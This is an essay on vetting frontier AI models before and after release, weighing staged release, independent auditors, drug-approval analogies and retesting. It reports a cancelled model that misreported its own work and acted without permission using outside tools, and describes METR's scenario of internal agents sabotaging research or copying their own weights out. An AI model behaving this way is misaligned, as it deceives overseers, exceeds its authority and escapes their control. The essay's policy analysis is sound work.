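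OpenAI acted before it had proof, much as the UCI did when a rider had a high haematocrit. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, its main rival, had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Each company may have been right about its own models. But without a common rule, the more cautious company risks losing customers to the other, and both were preparing to go public.

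OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Later that month it cancelled the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays a Wall Street Journal report based on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less lazy than the old one but worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

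A retest in 2028 might have found the same faults, but by then the model could have been deleting users' files for two years. Because the release was cancelled, there were no customers to compensate. Cancelling it was also better than what happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, which was released and then withdrawn.

The case is a limited precedent. Pearl gives OpenAI credit but regards GPT-6.1 Astra as a faulty product more than a danger, and a company has commercial reasons not to sell a faulty product. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on the market already, so it could cancel the successor and still have a model to offer customers. The hard test would be whether a company cancels a model that customers want, that rivals are about to match, and that is dangerous mainly to people who never use it.

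### Staged release

A developer can release a model in stages, to a few people first and then to more if nothing goes wrong, instead of either cancelling it or giving it to everyone at once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, while OpenAI kept the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Anthropic had gone further in April by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

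A small first stage usually reveals common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If 10,000 people use a model for two weeks, they produce 140,000 user-days. A fault that appears once in 1,000 user-days would show up about 140 times. But at the hypothetical rate used earlier, one serious incident per 100 million user-days, the chance of seeing an incident would be about one in 700. Developers also choose trustworthy people for the first stage, so it reveals little about what criminals would do.

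When a model has a dangerous cyber capability, the main benefit of staged release is that it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the model before attackers get anything similar. The first stage therefore has to last as long as the repairs, and a few days is not long enough to update every hospital's systems.

Staged release suits hosted models because the developer can stop at any stage or return to the previous one. A developer that wants to publish weights can host the model first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but the most demanding check should come immediately before publication. That check should cover what attackers could turn the model into, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did.

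### Danger before release

A check at release may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, points out that tests before sale make sense for products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model in secret. AI agents working for the company could also pursue goals that nobody gave them, for example by sabotaging research or copying their own weights to outside computers.

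The intrusions by Anthropic's models during safety tests have since supported METR's argument. Developers have begun to test earlier. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before wide internal use, and OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model's internal use. OpenAI also monitors everything its models do within the company, including their written reasoning.

METR wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before wide internal use at the latest. It also calls for better security, internal monitoring, disclosure of how developers make these decisions, and whistleblower protection. It still considers tests before public release necessary but insufficient.

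The checks can be arranged by what each step makes possible and how far a developer can undo it:

| Step | New danger | Can the developer undo it? | Check to make first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a stronger model | Theft of the weights | Only by deleting them before anyone copies them | Forecast of capabilities; security of the weights |
| Wide internal use | Misuse by staff; agents that exceed their instructions | Yes, but not harm already done | Tests for dangerous capabilities; monitoring |
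| Hosted release | Misuse and accidents among many users | Yes, but not harm already done | Tests of the model with and without its safeguards |
| Publication of the weights | Use of any modified version by anyone | No | Tests of the worst version an attacker could make |

A developer's internal work corresponds to a cyclist's training, and an authority that examines a model only on the day of its release will miss whatever happened during that work.

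### Proposals for mandatory vetting

Sexton wants Congress to require an independent assessment of whether each frontier model is safe before it is released. One option is to give the decision to CAISI, with a budget of at least $100 million a year. CAISI could easily use classified information, but it is part of the executive branch, so a president could pressure it for reasons unrelated to safety.

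The other way is to license private auditors, called independent verification organisations. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took this approach in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill they introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton notes that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. Developers would also pay their auditors, which could make the auditors lenient.

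The power to intervene during development addresses part of METR's concern. The lack of a decision before release is a serious problem for open weights, because a developer could publish them before an auditor had finished the audit. This matters less for a hosted model, since the Secretary could still suspend it after release.

### Where drug approval does not fit AI

Many advocates of mandatory tests have the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) call the FDA's method approval regulation, which they define as compulsory testing combined with the regulator's right to veto the next step. They argue that this method works for medicines because of conditions that AI does not yet meet.

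A drug regulator approves a specific molecule, but an AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or gives it new tools, so it is unclear when a changed model needs new approval. Businesses that deploy a model may make choices that affect its risk without having the knowledge or resources to test it. Drug regulators also know roughly what can go wrong. Doctors have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate how often it will occur. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way, and evaluators tend to test for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare such tests to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

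Enforcing these checks is also a problem, because regulators see much less of what AI developers do than of what drug companies and banks do. An American drug company can't easily develop and sell a medicine in secret, and government agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners. An authority could monitor the enormous computing power that training a frontier model requires, but developers abroad might remain out of reach, and a model published in one country is available in every other.

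These objections are strongest against a regulator that has to declare a model safe overall. Checking a model only for a published list of capabilities does not require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Similarly, the UCI barred a rider with a haematocrit of 52% without knowing how likely he was to die. The narrower check on models would still miss dangers not on the list. The regulator could deal with modified models by requiring a new test after any change that noticeably improves performance on the listed capabilities, though this would work only when a known developer makes the change.

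Carpenter and Ezell do not think their objections rule out approval regulation permanently. In 1906 the American government could remove most medicines only after they were on sale, and Congress did not require proof that they worked until 1962. They suggest that regulators could learn what they need to know from lighter rules, such as incident reports and registration. They also acknowledge that waiting is risky, because the first severe lesson might be a catastrophe.

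### False alarms, delay and power

A stricter check will stop more safe models. Suppose 60 frontier models come out in a year and three of them have a listed dangerous capability. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones will flag about 2.7 dangerous models and 5.7 safe ones, so about two out of three alarms will be false. Anti-doping laboratories deal with this by analysing a second portion of the sample. If evaluators gave each flagged model a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests made their mistakes independently, about 2.4 dangerous models and 0.6 safe ones would fail both. About four out of five alarms would then be right, but the share of dangerous models caught would fall from 90% to 81%.

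The second test could come after release for a hosted model, if the developer restricts the flagged capability in the meantime, but it has to come before release for open weights. A false alarm would then delay the release, but not for long if the evaluator works quickly.

It is reasonable to worry that checks before release would take too long. Developers release new models every few months, while Sexton notes that the FDA can take years. Because open models trail hosted ones by only a few months on cyber ability, delaying a leading hosted model for a year might harm its users and protect nobody. Sexton proposes that any decision to block a model should expire after a set time. Provisional suspensions in sport are also temporary, and athletes can appeal against them quickly. If a model could be released whenever the authority missed its deadline, the authority would have a reason to work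 fast, but that default would be dangerous for open weights.

The more difficult objection is that required checks concentrate power. Whoever can stop a release can favour one company over another or demand changes for political reasons, and the Fable order shows why developers might fear this. But leaving the decision to developers also leaves power concentrated, because a few executives are then in charge of a risk to everyone else. METR warns that companies that build powerful models in secret could gain enormous influence.

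Cycling dealt with a milder version of this problem. The UCI promoted races and ran the drug tests, so it had reason to avoid scandals. It later created a separate foundation to run the tests, with its own board and money from teams and race organisers. An AI evaluator could be similarly independent of the White House and the developers. It would also need published thresholds, written reasons for each decision and a court that could overturn a mistake within days. These measures would not prevent all abuse, but an official who wanted to punish a company would have to do so in public.

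Tests run before release will also miss hazards, for the same reasons that developers don't know everything their models can do. A company might also take a pass as permission to stop looking for hazards, much as riders took the 50% hematocrit limit as permission to dope up to it.

### What retesting still offers

Retesting is still useful because some hazards will get past any check. If a later test finds a dangerous capability in a hosted model, an authority has grounds to restrict the model at once and investigate later whether the developer was at fault, as sports bodies do with a provisional suspension. Even if the developer has retired the model, the finding may justify an urgent test of its successor, which probably has the same capability. Testers in cycling similarly use passport data to choose whom to test, and Schumacher reports that the number of positive EPO tests rose by 400%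 after they began doing so.

For open weights, a finding made after release is mainly a warning. Software makers can fix the kind of flaw the model exploits, hospitals can prepare for an attack, and businesses can check whether a product they bought contains the model. They can all do this before the authority decides who was to blame, so it should warn them first and deal with penalties afterwards.

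Retesting can also show how many cases the earlier tests missed. Retests added about 100 athletes to the 25 positive tests already recorded for the Beijing and London Olympics, so the first tests had found about a fifth of the cases now known. An AI authority could make the same calculation. Suppose its pre-release tests stopped six dangerous models and passed 40 others, and a retest of the 40 finds a dangerous capability in four. The first tests caught at most six in ten dangerous models, since the retest will have missed some too. Evaluators would then have some evidence for how large a safety margin to leave before allowing the next set of weights to be released.

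A developer has little reason to cooperate with any of this once its model is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the drug companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. An authority that wants to retest a model in 2029 should therefore require the developer to deposit an archive copy before releasing the model in 2027.
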